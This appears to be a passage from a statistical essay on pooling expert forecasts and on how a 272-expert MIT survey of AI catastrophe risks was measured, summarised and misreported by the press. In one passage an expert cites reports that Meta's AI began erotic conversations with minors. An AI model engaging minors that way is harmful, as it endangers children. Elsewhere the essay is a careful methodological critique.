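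The correction is especially risky for rare catastrophes. A panel will nearly always put their probability below 50%, in which case the standard formula lowers it further. With a = 2, the five experts' mean of 12.8% falls to 2.1%.

Yet the five experts may have good reason to think the catastrophe unusually likely. As *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* explains, the correction should, more precisely, push the average away from a prior probability, which is what a forecaster would say before seeing any specific evidence. If the prior is 50%, an average of 12.8% is evidence against the event. If the prior is 1%, the same average is evidence for it, and the organisers should raise it. The adjusted formula is

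new odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)ᵃ

With a = 2 and a prior of 1%, the 12.8% becomes 68% instead of 2.1%. Neither figure is very reliable, because the experts' information certainly overlaps and nobody knows the right prior for a catastrophe that has never happened. Without resolved questions of a similar kind, it is safer not to extremise.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

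Experts who estimate a quantity often give a whole distribution, and organisers can average distributions in two ways. Suppose one expert thinks that between 2% and 4% of a country's banks will suffer a serious AI-assisted fraud next year, with every value in that range equally likely, and another thinks that between 10% and 12% will.

One expert might be certain that a value lies between 2% and 4%, while another is certain that it lies between 10% and 12%. If the organisers average the probabilities, the combined forecast gives each range a 50% chance and gives no chance to anything in between. If they average the quantiles, they take the means of the two lowest values, the two medians, the two highest values and so on. The combined forecast then runs from 6% to 8%, which both experts consider impossible.

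Both forecasts have a mean of 7%, but the first has a standard deviation of about 4 points and the second about 0.6. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and colleagues, shows that the two methods always give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. That can be an advantage, because averaging probabilities tends to make the combined forecast too wide, just as it makes a yes-or-no forecast too cautious. The paper reports evidence from professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation that favours averaging quantiles. Taylor and Meng mention that the width can also be controlled by leaving out some of the experts' distributions and averaging the rest.

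The lower variance is harmful if the experts were already overconfident. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods on 49 expert studies with known true values. Averaging quantiles was the most precise method, but its accuracy suffered. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of its ranges at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, when about two or three rejections would be expected if the ranges were accurate. In 15 studies, the test rejected it even at the 0.1% level.

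The two sets of results may differ because the experts' views overlapped to different degrees. Economists predicting next year's growth work from the same published statistics, so their ranges probably overlap a good deal and averaging quantiles loses little. Experts on a new risk may have no common ground, like the two groups in the malware study, and averaging their positions is then of little use, whatever the method. For panels on AI risks, averaging probabilities is the safer default because the width of the result still shows the disagreement, though it may sometimes be better not to combine the answers.

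### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Forecasters who combine yes-or-no probabilities disagree about whether to replace the ordinary mean with the geometric mean of odds. Supporters of the geometric mean point out that the ordinary mean barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, it is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* also argues that, under certain assumptions, the geometric mean of odds gives the same answer as a Bayesian who treats the experts' opinions as evidence.

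It also did modestly better in tests on resolved questions. Satopää (2014) describes an earlier method that averages the logarithms of the odds and then extremises the result. On 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, that method had the best Brier score, and even without extremising, the geometric mean of odds beat both the ordinary mean and the median. The best amount of extremising ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9, and as in Baron and colleagues' test, the researchers chose it after the questions had resolved.

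A larger comparison used about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. When every forecaster had equal weight, the Brier scores were as follows:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with a = 2.5 | 0.131 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the improvement from switching to the geometric mean of odds. An organiser with limited time would therefore do better to get up-to-date answers than to worry about which pooling rule to use.

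The Metaculus results also show that an extremising factor can go out of date. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% afterwards. A factor fitted to the early questions would have pushed the later forecasts much too far towards 0% or 100%.

This change also weakens the case for the geometric mean of odds, which is usually more extreme than the ordinary mean when most answers are on the same side of 50%. It may have scored best in these tests partly because the forecasters were underconfident. If so, a slightly extremised ordinary mean might have done as well.

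*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for the ordinary mean. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears one expert put the chance of an event at 1% and another put it at 10%. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and there is no way to tell which, each estimate has a 50% chance of being correct, so the chance of the event is 5.5%.

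The difference can change a decision. Suppose the catastrophe the panel of five considered would cost $100 billion and a government could prevent it for $8 billion. The expected loss is $12.8 billion using the mean of 12.8%, so prevention is worth paying for, but $4.5 billion using the geometric mean of odds, which is less than prevention would cost. If a sixth expert joined and said one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.08% and the expected loss to about $80 million, while the mean would still be 10.7%. It seems unwise to let one very confident person overrule five others when the stakes are so high.

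Each rule is guaranteed to score better than the experts do on average, though on a different measure. The squared error of the mean, also called its Brier score, is lower than the average of the experts' squared errors by exactly the variance of their answers. For the panel of five, the improvement is 0.036 whether or not the catastrophe happens. The geometric mean of odds improves on the experts' average logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For this panel, the improvement is 0.12 either way. If the event occurs, the logarithmic score penalises an answer of 0.01% much more than an answer of 1%, while the Brier score penalises the two almost equally.

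The best way to combine experts' estimates depends on how the experts reached them. If each expert has weighed all the evidence, including the other experts' arguments, the geometric mean of odds has the better record on ordinary questions. If the experts rely on rival theories, of which at most one can be right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. Disagreements about catastrophic AI risk look more like the second case, since many of them concern whether a whole line of argument is sound. Tests of these methods don't establish which works better for catastrophes, because they used questions about events common enough to check.

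## When does a panel count as agreeing?

Researchers can calculate a mean or median however far apart the experts' ratings are, so a pooled answer doesn't show that a panel agrees. To claim agreement, they need a consensus criterion, a rule for how close together the ratings must be. Researchers choose this rule themselves, since statistical theory doesn't supply a correct one, so the same ratings can count as consensus in one study and as disagreement in another.

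### Choosing a threshold

Thresholds for consensus vary widely even within the health sciences, where Delphi studies are common. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* required at least 75% of the panel to endorse an item in two consecutive ratings. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* grades consensus as weak from 51% agreement, moderate from 61% and strong from 95%. A 51 to 49 split, which most people would call a disagreement, therefore counts as weak consensus.

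*Defining consensus* (Diamond and colleagues, 2014) systematically reviewed how Delphi studies define agreement and recommended criteria for reporting it. Saeri and colleagues drew on that review for the 272-expert study. Shang's *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* recommends the criteria as a foundation for future studies, but adds that researchers still argue about what consensus means. Researchers had also seldom documented how they carried out their surveys, so *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) examined studies from 2018 to early 2021.

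Most importantly, researchers should set the rule for agreement before seeing the answers. If 78% of a panel agrees, researchers choosing a threshold afterwards will find 75% more natural than 80%. The CREDES checklist, which *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces, recommends setting a criterion in advance unless the study is too exploratory for one. Researchers should also decide beforehand when the survey will end and what they will do if the panel doesn't reach consensus.

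A newer reporting guideline, DELPHISTAR, was itself developed through a Delphi survey. According to *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, the guideline's designers kept items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Of the 1,072 experts invited, 91 completed the first round, so the 75% describes agreement only among the small minority who took part.

Fixing the threshold in advance still leaves researchers some freedom. In *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, the organisers did this but could reword any statement that fell short and put it to another vote. Rewording may remove a real ambiguity, but it also gives failed statements a second chance to pass, while successful ones don't have to pass twice. If a borderline statement has a 40% chance of passing each vote and the votes are independent, it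 has a 64% chance of passing at least one of two votes but only a 16% chance of passing both, which the veterinary study required.

### Three versions of one rule

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to the ratings of each actor and each sector for each risk. Their paper and its supplement state the rule in three ways:

| Where it appears | Ratings within one point of the median | Ratings exactly on the median |
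|---|---|---|
| Chart captions | At least 90% | No requirement |
| Methods section | At least 90% | More than 60% |
| Supplement, on design decisions | At least 90% | More than 50% |

Suppose a third of the raters choose 2, a third choose 3 and a third choose 4. All of them are within one point of the median, so the panel has reached consensus under the captions' rule but not under the other two versions. According to the supplement, the researchers thought it too lax to declare consensus when experts split evenly across three levels, as they do here, so the captions may abbreviate a fuller rule. But abbreviation can't explain the difference between the 50% and 60% thresholds. A panel with 55% of its ratings on the median reaches consensus under one version but not the other.

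MIT marks areas of consensus with ticks on the project's website but doesn't state the rule there. Other researchers could apply all three versions of the rule to the experts' individual ratings and see which one reproduces the published marks. Until someone does, readers can take a mark of consensus to mean only that about nine in ten raters were within a point of the median.

The study has no consensus rule for severity because the researchers reasonably thought that a threshold designed for single ratings wouldn't suit answers spread over several levels. They report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophe.

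### Why agreement looks stronger at the ends of the scale

The panel reached consensus 81% of the time when an actor's median rating was 5, but only 14% of the time when it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. MIT reports the same pattern for sectors and attributes the disagreement about moderately vulnerable ones to uncertainty over how AI adoption will affect them. That may be right, but the rating scale alone could produce much of the gap in consensus.

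One reason is arithmetical. Because 5 is the highest rating, the median can be 5 only if more than half of the raters chose 5, so every panel with a median of 5 meets the supplement's 50% requirement. A panel with a median of 3 may not meet it. If 45% of raters choose 2, 10% choose 3 and 45% choose 4, the median is 3 even though only 10% chose it.

The 90% requirement might seem to favour the middle of the scale, since three levels are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5. An invented example shows why it can do the opposite. Suppose the experts' true opinions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of one level. Each expert rounds to the nearest whole number, and anyone whose opinion is beyond the end of the scale answers 1 or 5. Only the centre of the curve changes:

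| Centre of opinion | Within one point of the median | On the median | 90% rule alone | With more than 50% on the median | With more than 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.6% | 38% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | 93.3% | 38% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 5 | 93.3% | 69% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The experts disagree equally in all three rows. When opinion centres on 3, outliers can fall on either side. When it centres on 5, half of the experts would rate the sector above 5, by differing amounts, but they all have to answer 5, so the data don't show their disagreement.

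The size of this effect depends on the version of the rule. Under the version in the Methods section, opinions centred on 5 could pass with a standard deviation of up to about 1.17 levels, while opinions centred on 3 would need a standard deviation below about 0.59. That version therefore allows roughly twice as much disagreement at the end of the scale as in the middle.

The real experts evidently disagreed more about some ratings than others. If their opinions had always followed the curve in this example, nearly all the panels with a median of 5 would have passed and very few of those with a median of 3, a larger gap than the actual 81% and 14%. Opinion may really have been less spread out for the most vulnerable actors, but the two percentages can't establish that, because the rule would produce a gap in the same direction even if the spread were the same. This effect also undermines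 the researchers' description of their threshold as conservative, at least for ratings near the ends of the scale.

A better test would use the individual ratings to estimate the centre and spread of opinion separately for each actor and risk, then compare the spreads. Ordered probit models can do this, but they still require an assumption about the shape of opinion beyond 5, which nobody can observe.

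The panel usually rated infrastructure providers 2, and Saeri and colleagues report consensus on that rating for most risks. This finding may also depend heavily on which version of the consensus rule they used. A panel centred on 2 is the mirror image of one centred on 4, which in the example passes only the captions' version.

Chance can also affect the result when few experts rate a risk. Environmental harm had only 34 raters. In the example, 34 experts drawn at random from the population centred on 3 would meet the 90% requirement about a third of the time, although the population as a whole doesn't. A sample of 34 from the population centred on 5, which does meet the requirement, would miss it about a fifth of the time. With 163 raters, the largest number for any risk in the study, a sample from that second population would miss it only about 5% of the time.

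### Two camps under one median

Suppose 51% of a panel rates banking 5 and 49% rates it 2. The median is 5, so a chart of medians will show banking as "extremely vulnerable" and won't show that nearly half the panel considers it "minimally vulnerable".

This panel fails all three versions of the study's rule, because only 51% of its ratings are within one point of the median. A panel whose ratings were spread evenly over the five levels would also fail. "No consensus" can therefore mean that the experts hold two firm and opposing views, or that they have no shared view at all. An organiser should respond differently to each case. Two camps often have different arguments, or different interpretations of the question, that someone can identify and test. An even spread may mean that most of the panel is guessing.

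MIT describes a chart of responsibility and vulnerability on the project's website with the words "Longer bars mean stronger expert agreement," but in the paper's version of the chart, the length of a bar is the median rating. The panel split 51 to 49 would get the longest possible bar, which a reader relying on the website's description would take for the strongest possible agreement. A bar of length 2 could also represent complete agreement, if everyone on the panel chose 2.

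### Other ways to measure agreement

Researchers have several alternatives to counting ratings near the median. Suppose that four panels of ten experts each rate the vulnerability of banking:

| Panel | Ratings | Median | Within one point | Interquartile range | Van der Eijk's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | One 3, eight 4s, one 5 | 4 | 100% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Small minority | Two 1s, eight 5s | 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.20 |
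| Even spread | Two at each level | 3 | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Two camps | Four 2s, six 5s | 5 | 60% | 3 | −0.13 |

The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles. It is easy to calculate, but it can miss a minority of up to about a quarter of the panel. In the second panel, two experts consider banks "not at all vulnerable", but the interquartile range is still 0, the same as in the close panel. Saeri and colleagues considered a threshold based on this range but decided that readers would find it harder to interpret than the one they used.

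Van Der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed a measure that runs from 1, when everyone chooses the same level, through 0, when the ratings are spread evenly, to −1, when half the panel is at each end. It divides the ratings into horizontal layers, like slices through a bar chart. As the documentation of agrmt, a software package that calculates the measure, explains, the agreement in a layer without gaps is

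1 − (S − 1)/(K − 1)

where S is the number of levels that the layer covers and K is the number of levels on the scale. The final figure is the average over the layers, weighted by how many ratings each contains.

In the close panel, the bottom layer contains one rating each at 3, 4 and 5, so its agreement is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The other seven ratings are all at 4, so their layers have an agreement of 1. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85.

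Layers with a gap in the middle score lower, and a layer with ratings only at the two ends scores −1. In the panel with the small minority, the two 1s and two of the 5s form such a layer. The remaining six 5s form a layer that scores 1, so the panel's score is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.20. The measure detects the minority that the interquartile range missed, and it gives two camps a lower score than an even spread. The panel split 51 to 49 between 5 and 2 scores about −0.39.

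However, this measure is also distorted at the ends of the scale. For the three bell curves centred on 3, 4 and 5, it is about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.81, although the experts' opinions are equally far apart in each. The interquartile range falls from 2 to 1 between the first curve and the last. Experts whose opinions lie beyond the end of the scale all have to give the same rating, and no formula can recover the differences between them.

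Kendall's W measures whether experts put several items in the same order, so it needs more than one rating from each expert. It runs from 0 to 1. If m experts rank n items without ties,

W = 12D / (m²(n³ − n))

where D is found by adding up the ranks each item received, subtracting the average total from each item's total, squaring the differences and adding them together.

Suppose the panels also rate farming. In the panel with two camps, all ten experts put farming one level below banking, so they all rank banking first and farming second. The rank totals are 10 and 20, the average is 15 and D is 25 + 25 = 50. W is then 12 × 50 / (100 × 6) = 1, which is perfect agreement. In the close panel, five experts put farming one level above banking and the other five put it one level below. Both rank totals are 15, so D and W are both 0.

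The panel that disagrees most about levels thus gets the highest possible W, and the panel with the closest ratings gets the lowest. W is useful to a government deciding which sector to help first, since that depends mainly on the order, but it is of little use in deciding whether banks need help at all. With only five levels for 14 sectors, experts also have to give many sectors the same rating, so researchers would need the version of W that corrects for ties.

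Stability measures whether experts have stopped changing their answers between rounds. If all ten members of the panel with two camps repeat their ratings, the panel is completely stable but still divided. Another round would probably change little, and the organisers can report the split as their result. To measure stability properly, researchers have to track each expert's ratings, because the median and every other figure in the table stay the same if two experts swap ratings.

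A panel whose ratings are close and stable can still be wrong, since its members may have conformed in an earlier round. In the 272-expert study, the survey's pre-filled answers would also make stability hard to interpret. For a single rating, van der Eijk's measure is the most informative of these measures, because it gives each of the four panels a different value. But different patterns of ratings can produce the same value, and it doesn't show which level most experts chose.

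### Disagreements about facts and about values

None of these measures explains why experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues think disagreements about vulnerability are largely factual, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks. They think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

One expert was surprised that the others hadn't rated arts and entertainment as more vulnerable to toxic content, and cited sexual chatbots and reports that Meta's AI had begun erotic conversations with minors. Evidence about how often this happens, and whether it harms organisations in that sector, could change people's minds.

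Another expert argued that users should bear more responsibility for discriminatory AI than the developers of general-purpose models. The expert wrote that if knife makers were held responsible for stabbings, they would end up making only blunt knives. A panellist who wanted to hold developers responsible compared them to social media platforms, arguing that platforms should answer for misinformation even though individuals share it. These two experts could agree on everything that developers and users have done and still disagree about who is responsible.

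Many disputes mix questions of fact and value. One expert wanted to hold infrastructure providers highly responsible for discrimination because developers often switch on a provider's bias-detection tool and trust it to work. That argument involves a factual question about how many developers do this and a value question about whether it makes the provider responsible.

Experts can also mean different things by "highly vulnerable", and more data on fraud won't settle a dispute of that kind. It is therefore somewhat optimistic to call their disagreements about vulnerability "largely factual".

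Organisers can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking a second question with the facts given: "Suppose that fraud costs the average bank 3% of its yearly profit. How vulnerable are banks?" If the ratings converge, the experts mostly disagreed about the facts. If the ratings still differ, the experts mean different things by the words or care about different losses. For disputes that a Delphi can't resolve, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on a test of their disagreement. This works best on factual questions, where the two sides can agree beforehand what result would prove one of them wrong.

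## What does a published percentage actually count?

A published percentage can be a share of experts, a probability or a share of risks. The 272-expert study contains all three, and readers who confuse them can misreport the results. For example, they might report an average probability of one in five as a finding that one expert in five expects a catastrophe.

### Four percentages from one survey

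Suppose ten experts each spread 100 points over five levels of harm that AI-assisted fraud might cause. Seven of them put 2 points on "catastrophic", two put 25 and one puts 60. The experts also assess three other risks, to which they give average chances of catastrophe of 11%, 6% and 4%. The organisers could report four different percentages:

| What it measures | In this survey | Result | A published example |
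|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts who choose an answer | One of the ten thinks "catastrophic" the likeliest level | 10% | 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns |
| Average probability | (7 × 2 + 2 × 25 + 60) / 10 | 12.4% | 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities |
| Share of experts above a cut-off | Three of the ten gave catastrophe at least 10% | 30% | 47% of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction at least 10% |
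| Share of risks above a cut-off | Two of the four risks average at least 10% | 50% | 18 of 24 risks had an average of at least 10% |

A reader who knows one of these figures can infer little about the others. If every expert gives a catastrophe a 21.5% chance, the average is 21.5% and all the experts are above a 10% cut-off. The average would be the same if about 13% of the experts answered 100% and the rest answered just under 10%, but then only about 13% would be above the cut-off.

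### Points described as people

MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* is an interactive chart of the 272-expert study's results. Its notes correctly describe each cell as the average number of points the experts gave to a level of harm.

The experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings* page each spread 100 points over the severity levels, but the caption describes the bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". A reader could take the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to mean that about 26 of the 120 experts who rated that risk chose "catastrophic" and the other 94 chose a milder level. In fact, all 120 may have given "catastrophic" some of their points.

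MIT repeats this caption on its main results page, where it also describes the heatmap as showing the "percentage of expert responses" at each level. The chart of top concerns on the same page does show shares of experts, so the meaning of the percentages changes between charts without warning. The page also has a scatterplot of expected severity against the likelihood of significant harm. Both measures come from the same 100 points, so they are not independent evidence that a risk is serious.

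The "chose Catastrophic" caption was on the website on 26 May 2026, eight days before MIT Sloan announced the paper, and MIT may have corrected it since. The misleading caption about longer bars and stronger agreement, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Actor Vulnerability vs Responsibility Butterfly*, was still there on 12 August. In that caption, red means responsibility and blue means vulnerability, the reverse of the paper's chart. Someone who learned the colours from the website could think the paper's chart shows that the public is highly responsible for AI risks and only moderately vulnerable to them.

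### The study in the press

The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The outlet's summary of the article gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which is much closer to the study. The headline turned a probability into a share of scientists and replaced catastrophic harm with the capabilities that might cause it. Far more than one in five experts probably think such a catastrophe is possible, because even someone who gives it a 1% chance thinks it could happen.

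Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions in the next five years". The article did mention further down that financial losses and intangible harms also counted as catastrophes. The study's five-year period also had little more than four years left when the article appeared in late July 2026.

Axios also wrote that five risks stood out because of their higher probabilities. Saeri and colleagues had chosen those five for their average severity, which takes account of all five levels of harm. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe alone would give a different list, because governance failure, at about 14%, and AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, were left out, while false information, at 12.8%, was included. Axios also gave the impression that all five stayed above 10% with pragmatic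 mitigations. But competition between developers fell to 7%, and false information isn't among the five risks that Saeri and colleagues list as staying above 10%.

CFO Dive understated the researchers' finding when it reported that rogue or weaponised AI "poses 10% odds" of catastrophic harm by 2030. The 10% was the cut-off the researchers used when counting risks. Their average estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks were both about 21% without new precautions and 12% with pragmatic ones.

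The vulnerability ratings have caused confusion too. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* described dangerous capabilities and AI weapons as posing "extreme" risks to finance, national security and the information sector. The experts had rated how vulnerable those sectors were, not how likely the harm was. A house on a flood plain can be extremely vulnerable to a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

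Burnham reported the figures more carefully in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT Sloan. She wrote that experts judged 18 risks to have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe if nothing changed, and she listed the lower figures with mitigations separately. Keeping the scenarios apart matters because neither set of figures is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted the averages for dangerous capabilities in both scenarios, and thought the scenarios equally likely, would put the overall chance at about 17%.

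### How 18 of 24 risks passed 10%

The study's most prominent finding is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The researchers averaged the experts' probabilities for each risk and counted the averages that reached 10%. The 18 is therefore a count of risks and doesn't show how many experts gave any of those risks at least a 10% chance.

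The count depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, the headline would have been "24 of 24". Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions of severity could move individual risks across it. They also describe the result in some places as "at least 10%" and in others as "more than 10%", as does MIT on the project's main page. The difference would matter only if a risk averaged exactly 10%.

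The count also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is a single risk in the study. If the researchers had split it into cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, and all three had passed 10%, the headline count would have risen by two, to "20 of 26", even though the actual danger was the same.

Some of the averages are too close to 10% to show which side of it similar experts would be on. Saeri and colleagues give these 95% intervals for the five risks with the highest average severity:

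| Risk | Experts who rated it | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first four intervals are entirely above 10%, but the interval for false information isn't. Another group of 71 similar experts could easily have given an average below 10% for false information, and the count would then have been 17.

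The same is probably true of other risks near the cut-off. The width of the interval for false information implies that the experts' answers had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If answers for another risk were equally spread out, its average would need to be about 13% for the whole interval to be above 10%, even with 163 raters, the most for any risk in the study. With 34 raters, the average would need to be about 17%.

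A standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 12.8% also suggests that the answers were lopsided. No answer can be below 0%, so a few very high answers must account for much of the spread. More than half of the experts may have put the chance of false information causing a catastrophe below 10%, even though this risk could be one of the 18 in the headline. The individual answers would show whether they did, and Saeri and colleagues say they have made all their data public.

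### What the intervals leave out

Saeri and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. For false information, a computer draws one answer at random from the experts' 71 answers and does this 71 times, always from the full set, so some answers come up more than once and others not at all. It then averages the 71 draws. It repeats the whole process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

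The interval becomes narrower as the panel grows. If s is the standard deviation of the experts' answers and n is the number of experts, the interval is roughly

average ± 1.96 × s / √n

A panel four times as large therefore has an interval half as wide, but s stays about the same because adding experts doesn't make them agree more.

Suppose half of all experts think that a catastrophe has no chance of happening and the other half give it 20%. The average is 10% and the standard deviation is 10 points, whatever the size of the panel:

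| Panel | Average | 95% interval | Experts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experts | 10% | 8.0–12.0% | Half say 0%, half say 20% |
| 10,000 experts | 10% | 9.8–10.2% | Half say 0%, half say 20% |

The second interval looks very precise, although no expert's answer is anywhere near it. To see how much the experts disagree, a reader needs the distribution of their answers.

An average can be wrong even when its interval is narrow. If every expert has been misled by the same paper, a larger panel will narrow the interval without correcting the error. The formula also assumes that the experts are a random sample of some larger group and answered independently. Many panellists in this study nominated themselves, and all the panellists saw one another's comments before the final round. The intervals don't account for either, so they probably understate how much the average might change with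 a differently recruited panel.

The paper's supplement calls the intervals "credible" rather than "confidence" intervals. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the quantity in question. Whichever name is used, that quantity here is the average opinion of similar experts. Readers could mistake it for the true chance of a catastrophe from false information, and conclude that there is a 95% probability that this chance is between 8.9% and 18.1%.

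### Deaths, money or rights

The study's definition of a catastrophe makes the averages harder to interpret. Its highest level of severity covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, a worldwide loss of privacy and a breakdown of truth and trust. MIT FutureTech notes that if several kinds of harm were possible, experts were to use the highest level that applied. Each average is therefore the chance of reaching the top level in at least one of the ten ways, and it does not show how likely a million deaths are.

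Suppose two experts both give cyberattacks a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One is thinking of an attack on power grids that kills more than a million people. The other is thinking only of thefts and repairs that cost more than $100 billion. The average of their estimates is 20% for a catastrophe, but only 10% for more than a million deaths. When rating false information, some experts may have considered only whether people would still be able to tell fact from fiction.

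The definition also affects comparisons with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues mention an earlier tournament in which a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The average for dangerous capabilities in their study is about 60 times the top of that range. They point out that their definition is more lenient. That must explain some of the gap, but the tournament also had different participants.

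They add that their panel's judgements are broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten, so 10% would count as consistent with 1%. The Metaculus question they cite concerned 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold was a thousand times lower than theirs and its loss threshold was twice as high, so rough agreement between the two is only weak support for the panel's judgements.

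### Why the risks can't be added together

Adding up 18 risks of 10% gives 180%, which can't be a probability. A better calculation starts with the chance that none of the catastrophes happens. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If all 18 catastrophes happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%, but the 18 figures are compatible with either answer.

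The averages for the five risks in the table above allow a similarly wide range for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks overlap as much as possible, that chance is 21.5%, the same as for the largest risk alone. If they are independent, it is 63%. If no two of the catastrophes can happen together, it is the sum of the five averages, about 90%.

Many of the study's risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Other risks cause one another. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushes out an unsafe system and criminals use it to attack a power grid, experts could reasonably count the resulting deaths under competition, governance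 failure, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

The supplement says that the researchers who drew up the list of risks designed the categories to be mutually exclusive. But a footnote in the paper says that they put each risk in the most relevant category. Either way, one disaster could still involve risks from several categories.

Disagreement between experts causes another problem, even when the risks are independent. Suppose half of a panel gives each of 18 risks no chance of causing a catastrophe and the other half gives each of them 20%. Every risk then has an average of 10%, and combining those averages gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the first half of the panel believes the chance is zero and the second half believes it is 98%, so the average of their beliefs is about 49%.

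Researchers couldn't correct for this using the study's individual answers, because different experts rated different risks. Perhaps no one on the panel would agree with all the averages. The study didn't ask experts for the overall chance, which would be the simplest way to learn what they think it is.

Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that their results don't imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe. MIT Sloan similarly warns readers in its press release not to combine the figures. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, nevertheless says in the release that it is "incredibly worrisome" to see 10% across so many areas. The number of areas is a reason for extra worry only if the risks are at least partly separate. It adds very little if most of the 18 averages reflect the same few disasters.

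### Is a 10% risk intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that "many" risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably make mitigation mandatory. By the end of the paper, they write "most" instead of "many". The project's main page refers to "most established" frameworks, and MIT Sloan describes the risks as far above standard thresholds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* repeats the claim without giving a source.

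The paper cites two documents to support its claim about most frameworks. One contains the US Bureau of Reclamation's dam safety guidelines, and the other explains those of the US Army Corps of Engineers. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because both documents cover the same industry in the same country.

The claim may still be correct. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48. If a dam regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year, the AI risk would be about 200 times that limit. Even if the experts' average were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about twice the limit.

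But a dam regulator's limit usually applies to one dam. If a country had 10,000 dams that fail independently, all exactly at the limit in this example, it would have a 63% chance of at least one failure every year. A category such as "weapons and cyberattacks" covers the use of AI anywhere in the world, so it is more like all the dams together than a single dam. The comparison also doesn't work for some kinds of harm, because a rule about burst dams can't show how much loss of privacy a society should tolerate.

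These objections are weaker for the worst outcomes. Very few dam failures could kill a million people, and it is hard to imagine any regulator knowingly accepting a 10% chance of that many deaths. A more serious objection is that the chance may not be 10%. Engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with others that have failed, but the panel's figure averages beliefs about events that have mostly never happened, and it includes catastrophes in which nobody dies. The study gives governments good reason to investigate these risks, but it doesn't show that AI falls short of a safety standard that dams must meet.

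### Percentages of whom?

A percentage of experts also depends on the number of people it is a percentage of. Saeri and colleagues state that 79% of their sample came from Europe or North America, but only 211 of the 272 experts gave a region. The paper's table of participants uses several different totals:

| Group | Experts in the group | Experts who answered | Published share | Share of all 272 |
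|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or North America | 167 | 211 | 79% | 61% |
| Universities | 102 | 227 | 45% | 38% |
| Men | 184 | 269 | 68% | 68% |

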